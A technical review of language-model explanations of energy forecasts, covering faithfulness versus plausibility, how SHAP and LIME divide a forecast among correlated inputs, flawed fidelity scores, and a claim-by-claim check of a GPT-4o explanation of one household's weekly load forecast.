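# Language-model explanations of energy forecasts: faithful account or plausible story

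## What is explained, and what makes an explanation faithful

Energy forecasts estimate electricity demand, electricity prices, and the output of wind and solar plants. Grid operators, traders, building managers and households act on these forecasts, often a day or more ahead. Many forecasting models are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, so researchers now use language models to explain forecasts in words. The explanation may describe what produced the forecast, or it may be a plausible story about electricity that has little to do with the forecasting model.

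### Load, price and generation forecasts

A load forecast predicts electricity demand, from a single household's to a national grid's. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ElecLoad* that overestimates lead to unnecessary purchases of power, and underestimates raise the cost of late adjustments and the risk to the system. The inputs are mostly earlier values of the load, called lags (lag 1 is the most recent period), plus weather data and calendar facts such as the weekday and public holidays.

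Price forecasts use lags too, but prices spike in ways that demand does not, so modellers usually add market data. Solar and wind forecasts depend mainly on the weather. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, write that beyond roughly six hours ahead, most of a solar forecast's skill comes from numerical weather prediction. At shorter horizons, the plant's recent output and cloud images matter more.

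The forecaster is the numerical model that makes the prediction. Common choices are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and recurrent neural networks and transformers, which are suited to sequences. The choice of model often matters less than the choice of inputs. Khan and colleagues forecast the output of a small solar plant in Porto one day ahead, and the errors of their seven best models, measured as a share of the plant's capacity, were within 0.21 percentage points of each other. Using a fuller set of inputs, including the sun's position and the irradiance expected under a clear sky, cut the error by about 2.8 points.

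Arabzadeh and Frank (2025), in *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting*, reviewed 50 studies, and their lists of models, inputs and users give a picture of the typical cases:

| Forecast | Typical inputs | Typical forecasters | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Past load, temperature, humidity, hour, weekday, holidays, building data | Recurrent networks, transformers, tree ensembles | Grid operators, building managers, households |
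| Price | Past prices, expected demand and generation, fuel prices, neighbouring markets | Combinations of several models, recurrent networks | Traders, bidding agents, policymakers |
| Solar and wind output | Weather forecasts, past output, irradiance, wind speed and direction | Tree ensembles, neural networks, interpretable additive models | Plant operators, engineers, grid planners |

### Three ways of producing an explanation

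The explanation is the text the user reads, not any numbers behind it. A narrator is a language model that writes the explanation of another model's forecast.

A narrator can work from attributions, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a particular forecast. The usual method, SHAP, divides the forecast into a base value plus one part for each input. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) gives an example from a French household's weekly consumption. The forecaster, a tree ensemble, predicted 175.44 kWh against a base value of 152.00 kWh. The previous week's consumption had an attribution of +12.34 kWh, and the week of the year (mid-October) had an attribution of −8.12 kWh. The narrator received these figures along with the input values, a description of the data and the forecaster's error scores. It wrote a short bulleted text that named the previous week's consumption as the main driver.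 *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) describes a similar system for the energy use of buildings.

A narrator can also work without any information from inside the forecaster. In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave it only the history of a series, the forecast, and summary statistics such as trend and seasonality, and asked for a short report relating the history to the forecast. Their series were yearly figures from general forecasting collections, not energy data. If two forecasters produce the same numbers in different ways, the narrator receives identical material for both, so its explanations can reflect the difference only by chance.

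A language model can also make the forecast itself and give its own reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to read past load together with weather alerts, news and event schedules, work out when each event will affect demand, and output the predicted values. When it splits the forecast period into segments, it reports the rationale and uncertainty for each one. In the first stage of training, a teacher model wrote explanations, checked them against the true load, and kept or rewrote them so that they supported the right answer. The forecasting model therefore learned from explanations that fit a correct forecast, and these may not be the reasons behind the forecasts it makes itself.

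Language models still rarely both forecast load and explain the forecast. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of work on heating, ventilation and cooling, found that language models mostly write code or prepare inputs for specialised forecasters. A language model can also forecast without explaining anything. A wind-power test in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) requires exactly 288 values, covering two days at ten-minute steps, in a format with no place for an explanation.

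### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on earlier work to give the standard statement of the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, on which the rest depends. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the narrators above, a separate component trained on explanations that people supplied generates text about another model's decision. Such training favours convincing text but does not guarantee that the text is faithful.

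For the French household, the attribution for the week of the year was −8.12 kWh, so according to SHAP the season lowered the forecast. Suppose the narrator had written instead that colder October evenings were pushing the forecast up. Most readers would accept this, because heating does raise consumption in autumn. The sentence would be a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions it is supposed to report.

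That sentence is invented, but similar real ones exist outside energy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, checks one generated text that gives a borrower's age, income and intention to fund a venture as reasons for high risk. According to the attributions, all three lowered the risk. Three of the text's four checkable claims were therefore backwards, yet the prose was fluent enough to pass a casual review. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a likely cause of such errors: language models may flip the sign of attributions that seem counterintuitive, or change input values to fit expectations.

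Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. Correct answers are no better as a standard. If a load-forecasting model misses a heatwave because it gives humidity no weight, a faithful explanation will leave humidity out, and an engineer will find it odd.

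It is easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025), researchers asked a language model to infer from a household's total power signal which appliances were running, and to justify each answer. They compared the justifications with the signal and the true state of the appliances, and judged most of them plausible. This is good evidence that the reasons fit the data, but it cannot show whether the model used those reasons to reach its answers.

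Faithfulness itself has no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly about both, so the explanations should be similar too.
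- Some inputs matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Removing an input that the explanation ranks high should then change the output.

The independence assumption fits energy data poorly. Khan and colleagues note that irradiance, solar elevation and temperature all rise and fall with the sun, so a model that loses one of these inputs can often recover the missing information from another. Counterexamples to the other two assumptions are also easy to construct. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should instead assess faithfulness by degree, asking for which models and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. For a load-forecasting model, the answer may well differ between an ordinary day and a heatwave.

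### Three separate questions

When a narrator works from attributions, an explanation can fail at two points on the way from the forecaster to the reader, and the forecast can be wrong even if neither fails. That makes three questions:

- Text against attributions: does the explanation report the numbers correctly? *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) reduces what a text states about each input to its rank, the direction of its effect and its value, which a simple program can compare with the SHAP table.
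- Attributions against model: do the numbers describe how the forecaster arrives at its output?
- Model against world: is the forecast right, and do the relationships in the model hold in reality?

A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. For example, Nanduri and colleagues report a fidelity score that compares the forecaster's output with the sum of the base value and the attributions. The score covers only the attributions, so it would be just as high if the language model reversed every sign in the text. Khan and colleagues similarly separate the model from the world: a large SHAP value for temperature shows that the forecaster relies on temperature, but physical evidence is needed to show whether temperature changes what the plant produces.

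*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which explanations matched the attributions even though the forecasts were wrong. The researchers took 60 test weeks from the French household and falsified the lags, lowering past consumption in the cold season and raising it in the warm season, then reran the forecaster and SHAP. The new forecasts followed from the false inputs and the attributions matched the new forecasts, but both misrepresented what the household had consumed. The narrators described these attributions faithfully. A text about a January week could therefore agree with the SHAP table that low recent consumption had pulled the forecast down, even though the household had been using electricity at its normal winter rate.

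Forecasts can also be wrong without any tampering. At the 16.32 kW Porto plant, the model that Khan and colleagues examined over-forecast output by an average of 1.65 kW in overcast hours. They attribute part of this error to sorting hours by measured output, which selects hours that turned out cloudier than forecast. The rest can mislead readers, because when the weather model fails to predict cloud, an accurate account of the forecast will cite strong sunshine that never arrives.

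Strong accuracy can also occur with inconsistent reasoning, which the review of heating and cooling applications lists as a recurring failure in one group of systems.

The other two arrangements require different comparisons. A narrator that receives only the history and the forecast has no attributions to misreport, so a tester has to compare its text directly with the forecaster's behaviour. When the language model makes the forecast itself, the tester has to compare the reasons it gives with the computation that produced the numbers, which is hard to observe. Some mismatches would still be clear. *NSW-EPNews* (2025), a benchmark for electricity prices, includes a check for language-model forecasts that merely copy past prices or shift them by an offset. If a model had produced its forecast that way, any reason it gave about the weather or the news would be false.

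### How energy studies judge explanations

Researchers in explainable energy forecasting have mostly asked whether people can trust an explanation, and Arabzadeh and Frank found that trust means something different in each field. They narrowed 1,264 records to 50 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025 and scored each on four dimensions: how clearly it shows the model's overall behaviour, whether it tests its explanations of single forecasts, whether it serves a named user, and whether it is practical to run.

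In load forecasting, the prevailing standard is whether the explanation suits its user, such as a grid operator designing tariffs or a household that wants to know which appliances will use the most power. Price forecasting treats trust as protection against financial loss. The review's leading example is a "Trust Algorithm", which scores each forecast by how well its SHAP explanation agrees with the model's general behaviour, so that a trader can bid cautiously when the score is low. This is useful, but it relies on the attributions to judge the forecast and does not check the attributions themselves. In wind and solar forecasting, the standard is agreement with physics, and one framework scores models for "physical reasonableness". Only some of the work checks whether attributions match the model, for instance by comparing SHAP and LIME (another attribution method) with a reference made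 by altering the inputs of a wind-power forecaster.

Of the 50 studies in the review, 62% use methods applied after the forecast, most often SHAP. Fewer than 15% offer evidence that their explanations are robust, meaning that they remain valid when the data shift or the inputs change slightly. The review also says that 23% report how much computation they required, but that figure cannot be exact, because 23% of 50 is 11.5.

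Jacovi and Goldberg's objections also apply to this scoring. A study can earn full marks for fidelity and robustness by running perturbation tests, but also by reporting a "reasonableness" score or using a model that counts as inherently faithful. Agreement with physics is closer to plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. Fewer studies may therefore have tested faithfulness than the scores suggest. Similarly, a study can earn full marks for user relevance by naming a user and a decision, even if no user has tried the explanation.

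There are other reasons for caution. A single reviewer screened the studies and rechecked a fifth of the early exclusions two weeks later. The sample also includes studies outside electricity. The price group covers crude oil and stock indices, and the load group's most striking robustness result, that explanations stayed consistent in over 99% of cases, comes from a study of retail sales.

For narrators, the larger gap is the lack of written explanations. The outputs that Arabzadeh and Frank list for load and price forecasting are all charts, tables, diagrams, formulas or scores. Those studies can provide some evidence about whether attributions describe a model, but none about whether a language model reports the attributions correctly.

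## How a forecast is divided among its inputs, and where the division misstates the model

A language model that reports a SHAP table perfectly will still misinform the reader if the table attributes part of the forecast to an input that the forecasting model does not use. Whether this happens depends largely on what the attribution method substitutes for an input it removes, which the reader cannot see from the text.

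### Shapley values and the base value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the forecast as the outcome of the game. The calculation starts from the base value, the forecasting model's average output, which is the best available estimate when no inputs are known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. An input's effect can depend on when it is revealed, so the method averages over all possible orders.

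Suppose a forecaster adds 10 kWh to a household's daily load only if the day is both cold and a weekend, and treats unknown weather as mild and an unknown day as a weekday. The first input revealed adds nothing and the second adds 10 kWh, so averaging over both orders gives each input 5 kWh.

For n inputs, let v(S) be the forecaster's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The attribution of input i is then

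$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The square bracket is the change in output when input i joins S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In every order, the steps add up to the difference between the base value and the forecast, so the averaged steps do too. This property is called additivity. The French household's forecast was 23.44 kWh above its base value. The previous week's consumption and the week of the year account for a net 4.22 kWh of that, so the remaining inputs must together contribute 19.22 kWh, though additivity does not determine how much each one contributes.

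Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and gave a strong argument for using Shapley values. Among all ways of dividing a forecast into a sum of parts, only one has these properties:

- Local accuracy: the parts and the base value add up to the forecast.
- Missingness: an absent input receives zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

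*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a result of the same form. Both theorems show that the division is unique given a rule for representing absent inputs, but neither provides a basis for choosing that rule.

### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, approximates the forecaster with a simpler model that is meant to hold only near one forecast (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the forecaster on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then fits a linear model, usually limited to a few inputs, to the weighted outputs and reports its coefficients as attributions.

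In this procedure, the coefficients need not add up to the forecast. The copies are random, so two runs on the same forecast can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly non-linear close to the forecast, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result.

Lundberg and Lee found that a different set of weights turns LIME's regression into an estimate of Shapley values, a version they called KernelSHAP. Its weights depend on how many original inputs a copy keeps, not on distance. With four inputs, copies that keep one or three of them have a weight of 0.25, and copies that keep two have a weight of 0.125. Copies that keep none or all have infinite weight, which forces the fitted line to pass through both the base value and the forecast. This constraint makes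 KernelSHAP's parts add up to the difference between the two, even when its estimates of the individual parts are poor.

### What it means to remove an input

Most forecasting models need a value for every input, so to compute v(S) the attribution method has to fill in the absent ones. It can draw them from past records without regard to the known inputs, which amounts to assuming that the inputs are independent. It can condition on the known inputs, drawing only values compatible with them. Or it can insert a fixed baseline, such as the mean. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditioning, then offer independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the calculation.

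Suppose lags 1 and 2 are always equal, average 100, and both now stand at 120. The forecaster computes 0.6 × lag 1 and does not use lag 2. Its base value is 60 and its forecast is 72, which leaves a difference of 12 to divide between the two lags.

With neither lag known, the output is 60. With lag 1 known, or both, it is 72. The methods disagree only about the remaining case, in which lag 2 is known and lag 1 is not:

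- Replacing inputs independently returns lag 1 to its average of 100, so the output is 60. Learning lag 1 adds 12 whether it comes first or second, and learning lag 2 never adds anything. The attributions are 12 and 0.
- Conditioning on the data recognises that if lag 2 is 120, lag 1 must be 120 as well, so the output is 72. Whichever lag comes first adds 12 and the other adds nothing. The attributions are 6 and 6.

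Both answers add up to 12, and both are Shapley values. A Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero for a player that contributes nothing to any group, but lag 2 can still receive credit under conditioning because it reveals lag 1 and therefore changes v(S).

The answer 12 and 0 correctly describes how the forecaster uses its inputs, since changing lag 2 to 200 while leaving lag 1 alone keeps the forecast at 72. The other answer describes how informative each lag is. An analyst who knew only lag 2 could work out the forecast just as well as one who knew only lag 1. It is reasonable to want to know this, but a narrator that receives "lag 2: +6" will probably write that consumption two periods ago raised the forecast, which is false of this forecaster.

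Conditioning has a more general weakness as a way to describe models. The three forecasters below produce identical forecasts whenever the lags are equal, and the lags are always equal in this example.

| Forecaster | Attributions with independent replacement | Attributions with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × lag 1 | 12 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| 0.3 × lag 1 + 0.3 × lag 2 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| 5.6 × lag 1 − 5 × lag 2 | 112 and −100 | 6 and 6 |

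Conditioning cannot distinguish the forecasters because it compares them only on data where they agree. Independent replacement distinguishes them by evaluating each one on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a lag 1 of 100 with a lag 2 of 120. A linear formula still gives a sensible output there, but a tree ensemble or neural network has had no training data in that region and may return almost anything. The attributions will include that output.

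The last row of the table also shows that attributions that describe a model correctly can still make a confusing explanation. A text reporting that one lag added 112 and the next subtracted 100, for a forecast of 72, would bewilder most readers.

### Correlated lags in load and price data

Load data resemble this example. Demand is usually high when it was high an hour, a day and a week earlier, so these lagged values carry much of the same information, although they are never exactly equal. Temperature, month and hour also share some of that information.

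Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, list unrealistic inputs that arise in load forecasting when features are replaced independently: a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, 30 °C in winter, sudden jumps in load. Fixed baselines have other problems. If the baseline is a non-holiday, every ordinary day receives a holiday attribution of exactly zero, whatever the model has learned about ordinary days. The day of the week has no neutral baseline.

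Many energy forecasting models are tree ensembles, which analysts usually explain with TreeExplainer, part of the SHAP software. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer's default setting, "auto", chooses between two methods. If the analyst supplies background data, it uses the "interventional" method, which replaces absent inputs with values from that data regardless of the known inputs. If the analyst supplies none, it uses the "tree_path_dependent" method, which follows the known inputs down each tree. Where a split involves an absent input, this method averages the branches, weighting each by the number of training examples that followed it.

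The second method conditions only partially. A tree that never splits on lag 2 will give lag 2 no credit, as in the 12 and 0 answer, but the counts at each split include only the training examples that reached it, so they partly reflect the relationships between inputs. The attributions can therefore differ from those of either method in the example. An analyst who omits one optional argument may get a different table for the same forecast, and both tables will pass the software's built-in check that the parts add up. A study that reports only that it used SHAP on a tree ensemble does not give readers enough information to interpret its attributions.

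Researchers also disagree about whether conditional sampling explains the model or the data. Pesenti and O'Sullivan (2025), in *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI*, write that they use conditional expectations because they want to explain the models and not the data. Hertel and colleagues hold that conditional sampling tends to be true to the data and that sampling unrealistic inputs better reflects the model. The lag example supports Hertel and colleagues. Pesenti and O'Sullivan also may not have computed conditional expectations, because they used a Monte Carlo sampler from the SHAP software, and Lundberg and Lee describe Shapley sampling as assuming independent inputs.

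Pesenti and O'Sullivan's study offers a practical remedy for correlated inputs. The neural network for the French market takes 120 inputs and predicts 24 hourly prices, so each day has 2,880 attributions. Pesenti and O'Sullivan sum the attributions within groups, such as all the hourly load forecasts, so that offsetting parts cancel, and the grouped values still add up to the forecast. In the lag example, the attributions for the two lags sum to 12 for every forecaster and under both methods of removal, so a narrator could correctly write in all six cases that recent consumption raised the forecast by 12.

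Grouping works less well when inputs in different groups carry overlapping information, as past load and temperature do, because credit can still shift between the groups. It can also hide differences within a group. In the French model, a higher load forecast for the hours before 5 am mostly lowered the predicted prices, while a higher forecast for later hours mostly raised them, so Pesenti and O'Sullivan split the load group in two.

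### Testing attributions against known answers

Nobody knows the correct attributions for real data, so Hertel and colleagues built an artificial data set in which they controlled how the load was generated. They also designed a forecaster, SHAPformer, that can run with some inputs missing, so SHAP does not have to substitute values for them.

SHAPformer is a transformer, a neural network that computes how much weight to give each part of its input. Setting a weight to zero hides that part completely. The inputs form groups, one for each of the seven past days of load and one for each other variable, such as temperature or the hour. During training, each group has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the network learns to forecast from whatever remains. To explain a forecast, the researchers run the network on every possible combination of groups and apply the Shapley formula directly.

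SHAPformer is much faster than the standard approach, PermutationSHAP, which samples random orders of the inputs and fills in the missing ones from background data. For one load forecast with 2,184 input values, PermutationSHAP needs 4,368,000 runs of the model and took 484 seconds, against 0.60 seconds for SHAPformer. Across the data sets, SHAPformer was about 50 to 1,000 times faster. Much of the speed-up comes from grouping the inputs. WindowSHAP, which also groups them but still fills in missing inputs by sampling, took 3.5 seconds on the load data. On the artificial data, WindowSHAP took 7.8 seconds and SHAPformer 21.9, because each additional group doubles the number of combinations that SHAPformer must run.

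On load data from TransnetBW, a German transmission operator, SHAPformer was slightly less accurate than an ordinary transformer, with a typical error of 265.9 MW compared with 263.1 MW. On German day-ahead prices it was more accurate, with an error of €33.00 per MWh compared with €35.79. It took two to thirteen times as long to train as the other neural networks.

For the artificial data, the researchers obtained the correct answers by applying SHAP to the process that generated the load. They then compared each input's share of total importance with the correct share:

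| Method | Model it explains | Average error in importance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 |
| WindowSHAP | Ordinary transformer | 5.41 |
| PermutationSHAP | Ordinary transformer | 7.98 |
| KernelSHAP | Ordinary transformer | 11.09 |

For explanations of individual forecasts, SHAPformer's error was a quarter to a third of the others'. It attributed almost none of the forecast to two inputs that were pure noise, but it underestimated the effect of the month.

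These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. The correct answers describe the data, and the researchers computed them in a way that respects the links between inputs. For the two equal lags, such a benchmark would treat 6 and 6 as correct and penalise 12 and 0, even for a forecaster that ignores lag 2. The methods with larger errors were also explaining a different network, so some of their error may accurately reflect what that network had learned. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that if a model learned other patterns, a faithful explanation of it would differ from their answers.

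The SHAPformer paper argues that its method is true to both the model and the data, because training with hidden inputs teaches the model to use any of several correlated inputs and to spread the credit among them. This is partly convincing, since a network that has learned to forecast from lag 2 alone does not ignore lag 2. In ordinary operation, however, the network receives all its inputs and might rely only on lag 1. The attributions average over every combination of hidden inputs, and almost none of these combinations occur when the forecaster is in use. The method also explains only forecasters trained in this way, so a company would have to replace its existing model to benefit.

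On the real load data, SHAPformer ranked past load first, followed by the day of the week and the hour. PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP, applied to the ordinary transformer, ranked the hour and the day of the week first and gave past load much less importance. Either the two networks work differently despite their similar accuracy, or the methods divide credit differently, and the experiment does not show which. The researchers judged the results by whether they fit what is known about the electricity system, which tests their plausibility.

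In those results, the holiday input had a positive attribution on weekdays for two forecasts in December 2019. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the network treats low demand as normal for December and raises its forecast when a day is not a holiday. A language model given only the input's name and a plus sign could easily write, wrongly, that holidays increased demand.

Retraining also changes the importance assigned to each input. Across five training runs of SHAPformer, an input's importance varied by an average of 1.60 percentage points for load and 1.82 for prices. With the other SHAP methods, applied to the retrained ordinary transformer, it varied by less than one point. An operator who regularly retrains a forecaster like SHAPformer may therefore see its explanations change when nothing about demand has changed.

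### Rules for testing attributions on household demand

In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) of the University of Bamberg propose tests of explanation methods that do not require knowing the correct attributions. They tried the tests on models that predict yearly electricity use per square metre for 1,262 Irish households from 14 characteristics, such as the number of adults and the type of dwelling. They applied SHAP and LIME to a tree ensemble. They also tested two models that supply their own attributions, linear regression and an explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each input). None of the inputs were lagged values, so the study cannot show how the methods handle strongly correlated load histories.

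A method is consistent if it behaves alike on similar samples. Haag and colleagues split the households into five groups with similar distributions of electricity use and tested, for each input, whether the spread of its attributions differed between groups. The score is the share of inputs with no significant difference. SHAP scored 100%, the boosting machine 92.9%, LIME 85.7% and linear regression 14.3%. The last figure is a reason for caution, because it shows that an exact account of a model, with attributions that follow directly from its coefficients, can fail this test badly.

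Stability is meant to measure whether similar households receive similar explanations. The researchers sorted the households into between 2 and 50 clusters and recorded the most influential input in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the boosting machine averaged 0.716, SHAP 0.697, linear regression 0.660 and LIME 0.634. But the formula compares clusters with each other, rather than households within a cluster, and gives the highest score when every cluster has the same top input. It therefore gives a lower score to a method that reports that floor area matters most in large houses and electric heating in small flats, even if the forecasting model works that way.

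The faithfulness rule relates most directly to the forecaster. It sets the input with the largest positive attribution to its average and measures how far the prediction falls, then does the same with the largest negative attribution and measures the rise. SHAP and LIME can be compared fairly because both explained the same tree ensemble. The inputs that SHAP picked moved the prediction about 6% further than LIME's in the first test and 15% further in the second. The other two models pass almost automatically, as Haag and colleagues recognise, because their attributions come directly from the formula that makes the prediction.

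This rule would expose the error in the lag example. Setting lag 1 back to 100 lowers the forecast by 12, and setting lag 2 back changes nothing, so attributions of 6 and 6 cannot both be right about the model. However, the test covers only the top input in each direction. Like independent replacement, it also changes one input while holding correlated inputs fixed. With hourly lags, the forecast could change because the combination of values is unusual rather than because the input was removed.

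### A fidelity score that is high by construction

Nanduri and colleagues pass SHAP and LIME results to a narrator, and they score the SHAP attributions for fidelity and stability. Their fidelity score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{forecast},\ \text{base value} + \text{sum of attributions})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{forecast})}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two quantities and Var is the variance of the forecasts. For a neural network predicting the energy use of 2,503 buildings, the score was 0.998. For a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, it was 0.999. Nanduri and colleagues interpret such scores as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

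The score tests only whether the parts add up, and SHAP methods are built to make them do so. In the lag example, attributions of 12 and 0 score exactly 1, as do 6 and 6, 0 and 12, and 1,000 and −988. A low score would reveal a fault in the calculation, but a score near 1 shows very little about whether each part is right. In a separate task, detecting faults in power lines, the random forest scored 0.985. Nanduri and colleagues attribute the shortfall to tree ensembles being harder to approximate, but a mismatch in the calculation is a more likely cause. According to the SHAP documentation, the sum holds only if the attributions and forecasts cover the same samples in the same order and on the same output scale.

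A measure of fit is more informative for LIME, because its linear model is not guaranteed to fit well. Nanduri and colleagues define this measure as the share of variation in the nearby outputs that the linear model reproduces. They remark that LIME does not work well on the building data, but their comparison tables give numerical scores only for SHAP.

The stability score is higher when a slight change in the input moves the attributions less, relative to their overall size. On building energy, the neural network scored 0.719, meaning that a small change in the input shifted its attributions by about 28% of their size, while the random forest scored 0.982. On fault detection, both models scored above 0.98. The formula includes neither the size of the input change nor the resulting change in the forecast, so the neural network's low score could come from a forecaster that is itself sensitive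 to its inputs or from noise in KernelSHAP's estimates. Either would be a problem for a building manager who receives different reasons for two nearly identical buildings.

How the data represent building type may be part of the cause. Each type has its own yes-or-no input, and 93.6% of the buildings are either residential or commercial, so those two inputs nearly always have opposite values. Ignoring signs, they had by far the largest average attributions, 2.40 for residential and 2.38 for commercial, followed by floor area at 0.51. In both of the individual forecasts that Nanduri and colleagues examine, the two large attributions have opposite signs, as with the forecaster that gave 112 and −100. Much of the apparent importance of building type may therefore cancel out, and averages that ignore signs cannot show how much. The random forest, which was slightly more accurate, relied most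 on floor area. Summing the building-type attributions for each forecast would show whether the two models really differ in which input matters most.

A narrator can also misstate the units. The forecaster predicts the logarithm of energy use, so the attributions add up on a logarithmic scale and act as multipliers on actual energy. If the logarithm is natural, an attribution of 2.40 multiplies the estimate by about 11. The published list of what the narrator receives includes the prediction, the top inputs, their directions, and the fidelity and stability scores, but does not mention the scale.

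Nanduri and colleagues report the models' accuracy and scores for the attributions, but they did not evaluate the generated text, either by comparing the narrator's statements with the SHAP or LIME values or by testing them with readers. They prompt the narrator to analyse a plot and describe its visible patterns, although the system sends structured data and no image. The prompt also includes the fidelity score as a measure of reliability. A building manager could therefore read that an explanation is 99.8% faithful when the score shows only that the attributions add up.

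## How a language model turns the numbers into prose: one forecast checked claim by claim

For one week of the French household's electricity use, Lukassen and colleagues published the prompt, the full SHAP table, the generated text and the actual consumption, so readers can check the explanation sentence by sentence.

### What the narrator receives

The forecaster is XGBoost, a widely used type of tree ensemble. Lukassen and colleagues trained it on 140 weeks of data and tested it on the next 60. Its nine inputs are the totals for the previous seven weeks, the week of the year, and the number of French public holidays in the week.

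The narrator's instructions are the same for every forecast. The reader is a lay user who needs to understand why the model produced the forecast and how much confidence to place in it. The narrator may write at most six bullet points and 200 words, in plain language, though terms such as "lag" and "baseline" are acceptable. Nothing in the instructions requires it to keep to the supplied figures or to mark its own guesses. The data for the week follow:

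- a description of the data set, which consists of about two million one-minute readings from a house in Sceaux, near Paris, added up by week
- the type of model and its error scores on the test weeks: a mean absolute error of 20.55 kWh, a root mean squared error (which gives large misses more weight) of 25.04 kWh, and an R² of 0.69, meaning that the forecasts account for 69% of the variation in weekly consumption
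- the forecast and the nine input values
- the base value and the nine SHAP attributions, in order of size

The prompt contains no temperatures and no information about who was at home. It also gives no typical values for the inputs, so the only way to tell whether a week was high or low is to compare it with the other lags or the base value. The error scores are averages over all the test weeks, so the narrator has to comment on how far to trust this forecast without evidence specific to it.

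Even the input names can mislead. The forecast for 9 November 2009 has a week number of 46 and a holiday count of zero, although calendar week 46 of that year included Armistice Day, a French public holiday. Both inputs are correct because the researchers' weeks end on a Monday. The forecast is for the total from 3 to 9 November, and the week number is taken from the last day. The prompt doesn't explain this, so a language model that mentioned the holiday would be describing the wrong days.

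### The text for 9 November 2009

XGBoost predicted 175.44 kWh for this week. Adding the attributions to the base value one at a time gives exactly that figure:

| Input | Value | Attribution (kWh) | Running total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | | 177.366 |
| Week of year | 46 | +24.032 | 201.398 |
| Lag 6 | 162.277 | −13.501 | 187.897 |
| Lag 1 | 184.727 | −11.754 | 176.143 |
| Lag 2 | 216.379 | +3.363 | 179.506 |
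| Lag 7 | 189.772 | −3.246 | 176.260 |
| Lag 4 | 191.376 | −2.308 | 173.952 |
| Lag 5 | 166.269 | +1.771 | 175.723 |
| Lag 3 | 197.242 | −0.263 | 175.460 |
| Holidays | 0 | −0.019 | 175.441 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the published explanation. The first bullet point lists the week of the year (+24.0) as raising the forecast, and lag 6 (−13.5) and lag 1 (−11.8) as lowering it. All three figures are correct. The selection is also fair, because the base value plus these three attributions is 176.14 kWh, within 1 kWh of the forecast.

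GPT-4o's second bullet point restates the same facts in words, with one error. It describes seasonal factors as raising the forecast "slightly", but the week of the year has the largest attribution in the table, nearly twice the next largest. It makes up 40% of the sum of the nine absolute values and is larger than the forecaster's average error. GPT-4o may have confused this attribution with the *net* change from the base value, which was slight, at −1.9 kWh. A reader who skips the figures in brackets will think the season hardly mattered.

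The same bullet point lists "decreases in recent usage (Lag_6, Lag_1)" as lowering the forecast. Consumption did fall from the previous week in both cases, from 189.8 to 162.3 kWh at lag 6 and from 216.4 to 184.7 kWh at lag 1, but it rose in each of the four weeks between. The SHAP table contains no evidence that either fall affected the forecast. It shows only that a lag 1 value of 184.7 kWh lowered the forecast relative to not knowing lag 1.

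Most readers would take the phrase to mean that recent usage was low, which is also wrong. Lag 1 is above the base value, and the seven lags average 186.9 kWh. Only lags 2 and 6 fit the pattern one would expect, with high past consumption raising the forecast and low past consumption reducing it. The other five have the opposite sign. XGBoost may have learned that 185 kWh is low for the time of year, or the signs may depend on how SHAP divides credit among correlated lags. Lukassen and colleagues ran TreeExplainer without background data, and supplying some might have changed the values.

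The seven lags together contributed −25.9 kWh, so GPT-4o could more safely have written that the time of year raised the forecast by 24 kWh and past consumption lowered it by 26 kWh, leaving it just under the base value.

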